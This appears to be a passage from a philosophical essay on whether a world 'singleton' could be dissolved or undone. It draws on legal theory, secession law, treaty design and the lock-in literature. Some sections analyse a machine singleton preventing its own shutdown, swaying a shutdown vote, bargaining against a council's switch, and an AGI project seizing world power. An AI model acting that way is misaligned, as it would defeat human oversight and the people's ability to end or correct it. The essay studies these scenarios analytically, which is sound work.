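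Such a singleton may still be able to dissolve when the day comes, because Hart's formula applies only while a body exists. Hart mentions the constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey's view that Parliament could end itself by declaring its powers at an end and repealing the laws for electing future parliaments. Peter Suber, in *Conclusions and Explorations*, part of his book on constitutional clauses that amend themselves, defines continuing omnipotence more strictly, so that it excludes any abdication that cannot be undone.

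A singleton with self-embracing power could make its constitution unalterable, even by itself. It could also bind itself irrevocably to dissolve, in which case the repeal of 2199 would be void. Nothing in the model makes either choice more likely. Either would be final, so a singleton that had bound itself to dissolve could not later make itself permanent.

Suber doubts that legal authority can have this power. A god's will takes effect by itself, whereas a constitution only authorizes what people do. If one generation declares a limit irrevocable, a later generation can still remove it by coming to accept that no generation may bind the next. Hart makes the related point that people are always physically and psychologically able to break or repudiate rules. If the army, the courts and the public went along with the repeal of 2199, the parliament would stay in power despite the law of 2100.

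Any authority that changes the basis of its own power also raises a logical worry. Suppose a constitution allows amendment by a two-thirds vote, and the members use this rule to replace it with one requiring unanimity. The new rule gets its authority from a rule that contradicts it. The Danish jurist Alf Ross thought this made self-amendment logically impossible. Suber accepts that there may be a contradiction but denies that it matters, because legal systems do amend themselves this way and people's acceptance makes the result valid. A world parliament's act dissolving itself would likewise abolish the authority that made it law, and it would work if everyone treated the parliament as gone.

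### A duty not to resist and an inability to resist

A law can require a government to step down without taking away its ability to stay. A world parliament that commands the only army can ignore its own dissolution date, so its subjects have to trust it to step down. They would be safer if the army's weapons needed electronic codes that expired in 2200, because the parliament would then lose its power even if its members had decided to stay.

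It is hard to make a singleton unable to stay in power without ending it early. If the parliament can replace the codes in 2150, it is still able to stay and has only a duty to leave. If it can't replace them, it faces an event that will end its supremacy and that it can't prevent. On the standing reading of the threat-prevention condition, it stopped being a singleton when it installed the codes, since from then on it would lose its position however hard it tried to keep it. It may have been a singleton before that, because a parliament determined to stay in power would never have installed them. Similarly, Mackie's God could once have had the power to make other things independent of him, but after using it he would no longer have had unlimited power to act.

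The momentary reading gives nearly the same result. If an asteroid on course for Earth is already a threat, a clock that is already running should be one too. The parliament would then fail the condition from the day it started the clock, which is awkward because everyone would obey it for another fifty years. Bostrom's 2014 definition handles the case better. It requires only that an agency can solve the major global coordination problems, so the parliament's world would count as a singleton until 2200.

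A machine singleton might be able to resist its own dissolution but certain never to do so, because its designers gave it a fixed aim of shutting down on a given date. It would meet the condition on both readings, since it could defeat every threat if it tried. Its subjects would be as safe as if it were unable to resist, provided that its aims never changed. A human parliament could hardly offer the same assurance, because its members would all have been replaced by then.

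### Two rules for leaving a union

Existing unions have very different rules for leaving. Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state can decide to withdraw according to its own constitution, and then notifies the others. The Union must negotiate the terms with it, but if they fail to agree, the treaties stop applying to that state two years after the notification. Extending this period requires the departing state's agreement and the unanimous support of the European Council, where the members' leaders meet. The remaining members can therefore make leaving unpleasant but cannot forbid it. A state that wants to rejoin must apply for membership again.

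The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas v. White* (1869) established the opposite rule. Texas had sued to recover government bonds that its wartime authorities had sold. The Court could hear the case only if Texas was still a state of the Union, and Texas had voted to secede in 1861. The majority pointed out that the Articles of Confederation had declared the Union perpetual and that the Constitution was meant to make it "more perfect". It held that the vote to secede had no legal effect, and that a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

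On this view, no single state can lawfully undo the American union, but the states together can dissolve it by agreement, even though the Supreme Court calls it indissoluble.

Justice Grier dissented. He wanted the Court to decide whether Texas was a state "as a political fact, not as a legal fiction". Texas had no members in Congress, had taken no part in the last presidential election and was under military rule, so in his view it was not a state in the Union. He wrote that its right to secede had gone to trial by battle and that Texas had lost. His dissent shows the gap between duty and ability. Texas was back under federal control because the Confederacy had lost the war four years earlier, and the ruling settled only what this meant in law.

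The members of the European Union have their own armies, so they can use their legal right to leave in practice. The Soviet constitution also gave the republics a right to secede, but for most of Soviet history none of them could have used it.

### A federation with a right of secession

A world federation would stop being a singleton if a strong member left, just as an Earth government would if it freed a Mars colony. A small island's departure would matter less, because the federation could still overrule it.

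Advocates of a world state disagree about what to do with members who want to leave. Pavković sorts their answers into four types: allow secession, claim that something else morally outweighs it, deter it or make it a crime. James Yunker, who proposes a Federal Union of Democratic Nations, would allow it. His member nations could leave peacefully at any time and would keep their own armed forces, including nuclear weapons. The union therefore could not overrule a nuclear-armed member, so it would not be a singleton even while everyone belonged to it. Oughton, summarizing Glossop's work on world federation, would class such a union as closer to a confederation, whose members control their own armies and can withdraw when they like, than to a federation, whose members are committed to remaining.

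If the federation holds all the major weapons, it can be a singleton, but members can then secede only if it is willing to honor their right to leave. *New Thinking on an Old Dream* argues that an all-powerful world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons would be an unacceptable risk, and distinguishes it from a limited world government. Making the right to leave more reliable also makes the federation less able to stop an arms race.

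A federation can also end its own supremacy by expelling a member. The draft *A Constitution for a Federal World Government* (2018) has separate articles on nations' rights to secede and on expelling a member nation. Expelling a nation strong enough to defend itself would create the kind of rival a singleton must not have.

### A treaty that expires

Suppose 150 states create an inspectorate with the world's only powerful army. Its mandate lasts ten years, and renewing it requires the votes of two-thirds of the states. Then 51 states can end it by refusing to renew. If the treaty were permanent and repeal required two-thirds, ending it would take 100 states. An expiry date therefore makes the regime much easier to undo without changing what it can do in the meantime.

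Regular renewal also limits how long the regime is likely to last. If each vote has a 95% chance of passing, the regime has about a 60% chance of surviving ten votes and about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. The states might let a useful regime lapse because of a temporary quarrel.

A more serious problem is that states will prepare for the end before it comes. A state that needs six years to build a nuclear arsenal, and fears that the regime will lapse in year ten, has a reason to start secretly in year four, and so do its neighbors. To remain a singleton, the inspectorate has to be able to stop such programs until the last day, so on that day it will still be strong enough to refuse to leave. The states could give it weapons that stop working unless renewed, but then it could not prevent its own end and would fail the threat-prevention condition.

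### A machine that enforces a few rules

Bostrom's machine that guarantees security and otherwise stays out of daily life would still need enormous power, as would a singleton that only checks evolution, because each must enforce at least one rule on everyone. The machine could therefore stop anyone from switching it off, unless its designers had given somebody a switch that it could not block.

The designers could instead give the machine a rule to shut down if two-thirds of adults vote for it. If the machine reliably follows this rule, people can end it peacefully, and it remains a singleton on both readings until they do. It would also have to run the vote honestly, or let others run it, and not use its power to influence how people voted, because a machine that persuaded everyone never to vote for shutdown would be permanent in practice.

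### A moral code with no central organ

A shared moral code has no parliament that could pass a law limiting it, so neither of Hart's models applies directly. It ends when enough people stop following it. Hart imagines people beginning to break all their promises, at first feeling that this is wrong and later without that feeling. The rule that promises bind would then no longer exist.

The self-enforcing code that Bostrom describes could be surprisingly hard to abandon, because its followers favor one another. Let x be the share of people who follow the code, let bx be the average benefit a follower receives from other followers, and let c be the cost of following it. Following the code pays if:

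bx > c, or x > c/b

With b = 10 and c = 4, the threshold is 40%. When everyone follows the code, a person who stops saves 4 but loses 10, so people might all privately want to be rid of it and still keep obeying it. If more than 60% stopped at about the same time, the remaining followers would do better to stop too, and the code would collapse. The code is therefore practically irreversible for any one person, but a large majority could undo it without anyone's permission if they coordinated.

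Such a collapse is not a defeat if everyone changes their mind together. But if 39% remain loyal and cannot hold back the rest, the loyalists have failed to prevent a threat.

| Design | Who can end it | Whether the central agency must consent | Momentary reading | Standing reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation that holds all major weapons | A strong member that leaves | Not in law, but in practice | Singleton | Singleton if it could always stop a secession |
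| Federation whose members keep nuclear weapons | A strong member that leaves | No | Not a singleton | Not a singleton |
| Expiring treaty, with an inspectorate that could refuse to leave | States that vote against renewal | Not in law, but in practice | Singleton | Singleton if it could always defeat the states |
| Expiring treaty, with weapons that stop working | States that vote against renewal | No | Not a singleton, if a running clock is a threat | Not a singleton |
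| Machine with no outside switch | The machine | Yes | Singleton | Singleton if nobody could ever defeat it |
| Machine with a switch it cannot block | Whoever holds the switch | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Shared moral code | A large enough group of followers | There is no central agency | Singleton if followers can stop every challenger | Singleton if loyal followers could always stop the rest |

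### Whether the power to dissolve is the real supremacy

One might object that an agency was never supreme if someone else can dissolve it. If a council of seven people can switch off the machine that governs the world, perhaps the council is the singleton and the machine is subordinate to it.

Hart discusses a case that helps to test this. Suppose Parliament fixes a minimum wage for engineers and adds that no bill on engineers' pay shall become law, and this rule cannot be repealed, without the Engineers' Union's approval. A defender of the law could say that Parliament has redefined the lawmaker for this topic as Parliament and the union together, rather than binding its successors. Hart builds up to this argument in steps. If Parliament can abolish itself, perhaps it can hand all its powers to another body, such as the Manchester Corporation, the city's local government. If it can do that,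 perhaps it can give away only part of its power, by sharing control over certain topics. He thinks the existing rules do not settle whether the argument succeeds, so a court would have to decide.

Nobody would say that the Engineers' Union governed Britain under this law, since Parliament would still decide everything else alone. But the council's switch, unlike the union's veto, affects everything the machine does, so the council could threaten to use it in a dispute about any topic.

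How much control the threat gives the council depends on whether the machine believes it. Shutting down a machine that prevents nuclear war would harm the council too, and the council could do it only once. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the council would carry out the threat. If shut down, the machine would lose 1,000 units of whatever it values, so refusing a demand has an expected loss of 10. It will give in to a demand that would lose it 5 units and refuse one that would lose it 50. The council can therefore get its way in small matters even if the machine thinks it would almost certainly not carry out the threat. It could dictate everything only if the machine were nearly sure that it would.

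The objection is therefore partly right. The machine is not supreme by itself, but usually neither is the council, which can end the machine's rule but cannot direct the machine. If the two cooperate well enough, they may form a single agency at the highest level, and the world may still be a singleton. If they are hostile, there are two independent powers at that level.

In other designs, the objection does not apply to anyone in particular. If the whole population can dissolve a world republic by voting, the voters are the supreme agency, but that is what people ordinarily mean by a democracy. An automatic clock ends the regime without giving anyone the power to do so. If each of twenty nuclear-armed members can leave a federation, none can overrule the other nineteen, so there is no supreme agency.

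### Safety pacts and diverse societies

A singleton's aims may change before the date it is supposed to dissolve. In a footnote to his 2004 paper, Bostrom suggests a remedy for a similar problem in individuals, whose basic values might change when they acquire new mental abilities. A person could make a "safety pact" in advance, giving agents they trust the power to reverse the modifications if the agents believe that the person, before the change, would not have approved of its effects. An upload could also copy itself first and give the copy the authority to reverse the changes within a certain period.

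A machine singleton could adopt a safety pact, although Bostrom does not propose such pacts for singletons. It might store an earlier version of itself and let that version inspect every upgrade. If the original machine intended to dissolve in 2200, the pact would help prevent upgrades from removing that intention.

The pact would protect a bad intention as well as a good one, because it reverses changes that the earlier self would not have approved of. A machine that set out to rule forever would use it to undo any change that made it willing to stop. A safety pact therefore makes a singleton's modifications reversible but can make the singleton itself more durable. It also works only if the overseers can overpower the modified machine, and overseers who can do that hold a switch much like the council's.

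Bostrom also suggests that a good singleton might preserve different societies and regions within itself, which bears more directly on whether people could undo it. People in one region could see that another had better schools or fewer prisoners and demand the same, as they might once have done after looking at a foreign country.

Diverse regions would also make a dissolution easier to survive. A region with its own courts, farms and engineers can take over when the central agency goes. But if a single machine has run every power station for three hundred years, people may have the legal right to dissolve it and still be unable to do without it. People in regions with very different laws might also find it easier to imagine living apart, though the regions might go to war more easily too.

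The regions would keep their independence only as long as the singleton allowed it. An agency that can prevent every threat to its supremacy can also close a region's schools and replace its courts. If the regions were strong enough to stop this, they would be independent powers, and the world would be multipolar again.

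## Singletons and lock-in: how the two ideas differ

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" to mean that some feature of the world, such as its rulers, its values or its distribution of property, is fixed for a very long time or forever. Lock-in is about how much can still change later, whereas whether the world is a singleton depends on who is in charge now. People could therefore dissolve a singleton and still be unable to undo what it did. For example, a world government might auction off every nearby star system in 2150 and disband in 2160, and the buyers' heirs might still own those systems a million years later.

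Singletons and lock-in are easy to confuse because a singleton with good enough technology might be able to lock in almost anything it chose. Some later definitions of "singleton" also include permanence.

### The word "permanently"

One common encyclopedia definition describes the agency at the top as capable of "permanently preventing" threats to its supremacy. Bostrom's definitions do not include the word "permanently". LessWrong's *Singleton*, an entry in the wiki of a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, also omits it from an almost identical sentence, which describes the agency as capable of "preventing internal or external threats to its supremacy". Pablo's EA Forum entry does not mention threats.

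The LessWrong editors started with the wording of Bostrom's 2005–06 note and later shortened it. The shorter version drops the word "any" before "threats", but it makes the ability more clearly a part of what a singleton is. None of the successive versions has "permanently", although the editors could be fussy about single words. (One of them fought a long edit war over whether a singleton keeps everything inside it within strict "parameters" or "perimeters", and finally settled on "limits".)

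The encyclopedia sentence is so close to LessWrong's that one probably derives from the other. If so, someone added or removed the adverb, but it is unclear who or when. According to the bibliography of Pablo's entry, the encyclopedia article dates from May 2010, four years after a journal published Bostrom's note.

Even with the word "permanently", the definition does not make a singleton permanent. Preventing a threat permanently may only mean stopping that particular threat from ever returning. A government that destroyed the last stock of a deadly virus might have done this, and it could still fall to a rebellion. If the phrase instead means that no threat will ever succeed, it amounts to the standing reading of the threat-prevention condition, which still allows a singleton to dissolve itself.

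The encyclopedia account also claims that nobody can ever undo the consequences of a bad singleton, because singletons are so stable. The LessWrong entry claims only "strong stability". But a regime's stability doesn't determine whether its effects are permanent. As the LessWrong entry points out, a singleton might obliterate civilization upon coming to power. Even if it broke down a week later, nobody could undo the consequences.

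### What people mean by lock-in

Pablo also edited EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, which defines lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". That definition includes permanence, while the singleton definition Pablo edited does not mention duration.

Most other writers require less than that. The philosopher William MacAskill popularized the term in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In a passage that opens Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), he compares society to hot glass, which can still be shaped but may cool and become "much harder to change". He thinks history shows a pattern of early plasticity and later rigidity. Crooked Timber calls this contentious, along with his claims that society is relatively plastic today and that people can shape the values of the future. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on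 Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson quotes a stronger claim from the book, that a ruling ideology "could in principle persist as long as civilization does".

*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by the founder of Formation Research, counts a feature as locked in if it becomes stable for centuries, millennia or longer. By that standard, China's monopoly on silk was locked in, even though it ended after two thousand years. The post also traces the concept of AI lock-in to Bostrom in 2005, presumably to his note on singletons, although that note is mostly about other things.

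Lock-in can happen without a ruler. *What is lock-in* lists several models from economics and game theory, including vendor lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because switching would cost too much, and the tragedy of the commons, where many people ruin a shared resource that each would like to preserve.

MacAskill has since explained why "lock-in" is hard to define, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. If "locked in" means that nobody can leave a state, it excludes rulers who could change their policy at any time but never want to, and MacAskill regards these as central cases. If it means only that a state will probably persist, much depends on what counts as the same state. A society stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust is always changing. Likewise, if the United States or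 China came to dominate the world, the winner might later change its form of government completely, but which country had won could still matter a great deal to the far future.

MacAskill thinks the best definition of lock-in is the one in *AGI and Lock-in*. A feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. He concludes that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence. By his definition, an event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise and it predictably changes the value of the future for a good part of civilization's remaining life.

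The two are not quite the same, though. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world will end up under a permanent dictatorship. Then a dictator takes over the world, and the chance rises to 60%. This is an enormous path-dependent effect, but the outcome is now less certain than it was before, so by the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* the takeover has not locked it in. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy, where p is the probability of a yes:

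H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H is 0.47 bits when p is 10%, 0.97 bits when p is 60% and 0.19 bits when p is 97%. Forming a singleton can therefore make the long-term future more uncertain, at least for a while. Lock-in would come only later, if the dictator's control became so secure that p rose well above 90%.

### Four combinations

A world can be a singleton or not, and it can be locked in or not, and all four combinations are possible.

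| | Lock-in | No lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world power whose machines enforce an unchangeable constitution | An interim world government that must renegotiate its powers |
| No singleton | Independent star systems that nobody can conquer | Today's world, if its future is still open |

The institution run by loyal machines in *AGI and Lock-in* is an example of a singleton with lock-in. MacAskill asks readers to imagine that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He adds that a future dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens, because it could design them to approve of it.

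Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a possible case of a singleton without lock-in. It considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage and became a de facto world government. The project might automate almost the whole economy, quickly build an army and disarm every other power without bloodshed. In case this happens, the paper suggests that a coalition of democratic countries should run the project under an explicitly interim arrangement. They would agree in advance to renegotiate it after a certain number of years, as the members of the satellite organization Intelsat did, because people would design a better world government after more thought and with help from AI. Until they renegotiated, the world might be a singleton whose long-term constitution nobody had chosen.

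Even a world dictator would not necessarily cause lock-in. MacAskill accepts that a dictator might later give up power or think hard about what to value, but he doesn't expect it. People tend to improve their moral views when others argue with them, and a dictator doesn't have to listen to opposing arguments.

A singleton might also keep options open for longer than independent powers could. If several powers can settle space and each keeps whatever it reaches first, any power that waits risks losing territory to the others, so they may divide up the galaxy before anyone has thought about how to share it. A singleton could postpone settlement for ten thousand years without losing anything to a rival.

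Such a race could also produce lock-in without a singleton. Suppose a hundred independent groups settle different star systems, and defending a system is always much easier than conquering one. Each group could keep its systems indefinitely. They might sell or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Defenders have lost such advantages before, as when cannon made castles easier to capture, but MacAskill thinks this one might become permanent if it lasted until there were no more weapons to invent.

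A stable agreement among several powers is a less clear case. MacAskill suggests that two countries could make a treaty permanent by building all their military and police machines to obey it, if each could inspect the other's machines. Neither country could then break the treaty or overrule the other. Bostrom argues that anything able to enforce a treaty about vital security on its signatories is in effect a singleton, and these machines could enforce such a treaty. But if the treaty only fixed a border, calling it the world's highest decision-making agency would be odd, since the two governments would decide everything else separately. The broader the treaty, the more the world would look like a singleton.

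The last combination, neither a singleton nor lock-in, describes today's world if MacAskill is right that society can still be shaped. He does think some past choices could turn out to last. The American founders put liberal values into a constitution that has survived for more than two centuries. If the United States builds superintelligence first and the resulting world order enforces those values, the founders will have influenced the far future in roughly the direction they wanted. By the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, though, the founders did not lock in those values in 1787, because the outcome is still very uncertain.

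### How existential risk brings in permanence

Much of the writing about permanent world governments is about existential risk. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A temporary tyranny does not qualify, however cruel. Bostrom gives a decade-long Nazi-style Reich as an example of a global disaster that humanity could recover from. If he means a Reich that ruled the whole world, it would be a singleton for ten years.

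Two entries on Bostrom's list of existential risks involve world governments, and in both he treats stability as an extra condition. In one, a religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and stops technological progress. He says this might be permanent if surveillance or mind control had made the government safe from insurrection. He adds that other static societies might have the same effect without a world government. The other is an intolerant world government that "is formed, is stable, and decides to realize only a very small part" of what would be possible. If every world government were stable once formed, he would not need to mention stability separately.

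In an appendix to the same paper, Bostrom presents a singleton as a possible remedy for existential risk, because it could stop evolution from "gradually but irrevocably" eliminating what people value. A world without a singleton could therefore lose its potential permanently because nobody could stop the process. His definition of a singleton in the appendix does not specify how long it lasts.

In 2004, Bostrom presented a "global and permanent" oppressive regime as only one of the risks that creating a singleton might increase. He needed both adjectives because a regime can be global without being permanent, as a worldwide Reich that lasted a decade would be.

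In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the language of lock-in for existential risk as a whole. He describes losing our potential as getting "locked into a bad set of futures". These could be futures without humans, without civilization, or with a civilization that has little or no value. The last kind is an unrecoverable dystopia. The introduction sets aside new dark ages, though they would be terrible, because the book is about permanent destruction.

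Only some of Ord's dystopias involve a ruler. According to the EA Forum's summary of his typology, a dystopia may be wanted by nobody living in it, by only some, or by most. If nobody wants it, competition or some other failure to coordinate has most likely trapped people in it, and a singleton might have been able to fix that failure. If most people want it, there may be an agency that could end it but never will.

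Books about existential risk mostly discuss permanent world governments, because temporary ones are outside their subject. This doesn't mean that every world government would be permanent, just as a book about fatal car accidents doesn't imply that every crash is fatal.

An outcome can also be permanent in one respect but not in others. Human extinction, for example, would lock in the absence of humans but probably not the absence of civilization. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilization eventually. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50%. With both chances at 50%, our region would stay without a civilization in about a quarter of cases.

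### From coordination to irreversibility

Someone who thinks that a singleton is permanent by definition might argue as follows.

1. Serious global coordination needs a singleton.
2. Singletons are permanent.
3. Therefore, once the world has achieved serious global coordination, nobody can ever undo it.

Bostrom accepts something close to the first premise, at least for treaties about the vital security of rival states, but he does not draw this conclusion. Whether the premises are true depends on how one reads the threat-prevention condition in them.

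On the momentary reading, the first premise is plausible but the second is false. Suppose the world bans a weapon and an inspectorate enforces the ban for fifty years. The inspectorate needs enough power to stop the cheaters who appear during those years, and that power may well make it a singleton. But it may lose that power in the fifty-first year, and the ban may then collapse.

On the standing reading, the second premise is nearly true, since nobody could remove such a singleton unless it let them. But this reading makes the first premise false. To enforce the ban, the inspectorate has to be able to defeat the cheaters of its own time, but it doesn't need to be able to defeat a rebellion in the year 9000. The argument seems to work only because "singleton" changes meaning between the premises.

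Even if both premises were true, the singleton could still dissolve itself, or stay in power but stop coordinating, for instance by repealing the tax that was holding back evolution. At most, the premises imply that outsiders and subjects cannot undo the coordination against the singleton's will.

Bostrom's more recent vulnerable world hypothesis gives the argument some support, because it suggests that the world may need strong coordination for a very long time. The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. In one of his thought experiments, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric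 current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments would have to police this for as long as people remembered the method and had no defense against it.

That is a reason to want lasting governance, but it does not show that anyone could provide it. The need might also end if somebody invented a defense. Humanity might recover from the devastation Bostrom defines, so the hypothesis does not depend on permanence in the way his definition of existential risk does.

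### What a temporary singleton could make permanent

The best reply to these objections is that a singleton's permanence may hardly matter, because even a short-lived one could make choices that last. MacAskill says he cares much more about whether values persist than whether a particular person or regime does.

A temporary singleton could cause lasting lock-in through space settlement. If defenders have a permanent advantage, a world government needs to last only long enough to hand out the star systems. It could also cause lock-in through the design of minds. A world dictator could order that every new digital mind must want to obey a certain religious teacher and must also want to keep this preference. If these minds made up 99% of the population when the dictator fell, the preference would probably survive, because none of them would want to change it even though they could.

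A cautious interim government might also lock something in by accident. *AGI and World Government* recommends giving each member of the coalition a fixed share of the votes, so that no country can seize power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. It admits that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair. Suppose two countries each have 100 million people and half the votes, and one grows 3% a year while the other stays the same size. After a century, a citizen of the smaller country would have about 19 times the voting power of a citizen of the larger one. The interim arrangement is supposed to end long before then, but the smaller country would have a strong reason to block any change.

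A temporary singleton might also use its time in power to make itself last, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests for institutions in general. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In his example, the leaders of a world government use ten fairly secure years to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. If each step has a 95% chance of success, the government has a 0.95ⁿ chance of completing n steps, for a total of 10(2ⁿ − 1) years in power.

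| Steps | Years in power | Chance of lasting that long | Chance with the same 5% risk every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 150 | 81% | 46% |
| 7 | 1,270 | 70% | 0.15% |
| 17 | 1.3 million | 42% | Practically zero |

Even this government is certain to fall eventually, because 0.95ⁿ approaches zero as n grows. But it has a fair chance of lasting a million years, even though its leaders could secure only ten years at the start.

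MacAskill thinks that leaders would usually want to stay in power. Whatever they value, power helps them protect it, and they may think it reckless to let a fascist or communist movement take over later. If medicine let them live indefinitely, self-interest would also give them a reason to stay. He expects that rapid improvement in AI would probably leave one country or alliance far stronger than the rest, and that this dominant power would then be likely to protect its position.

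The reply refutes the view that a temporary singleton must be harmless. It does not show that global coordination is irreversible, because much of what a singleton does is easy to reverse. A later government can repeal a tax or reopen a closed border, but it can't bring back an exterminated people, and it may be unable to take back a star system. An interim world government would therefore need limits on what it could do as well as on how long it could rule. For example, its founders might forbid it to allocate territory beyond the solar system.
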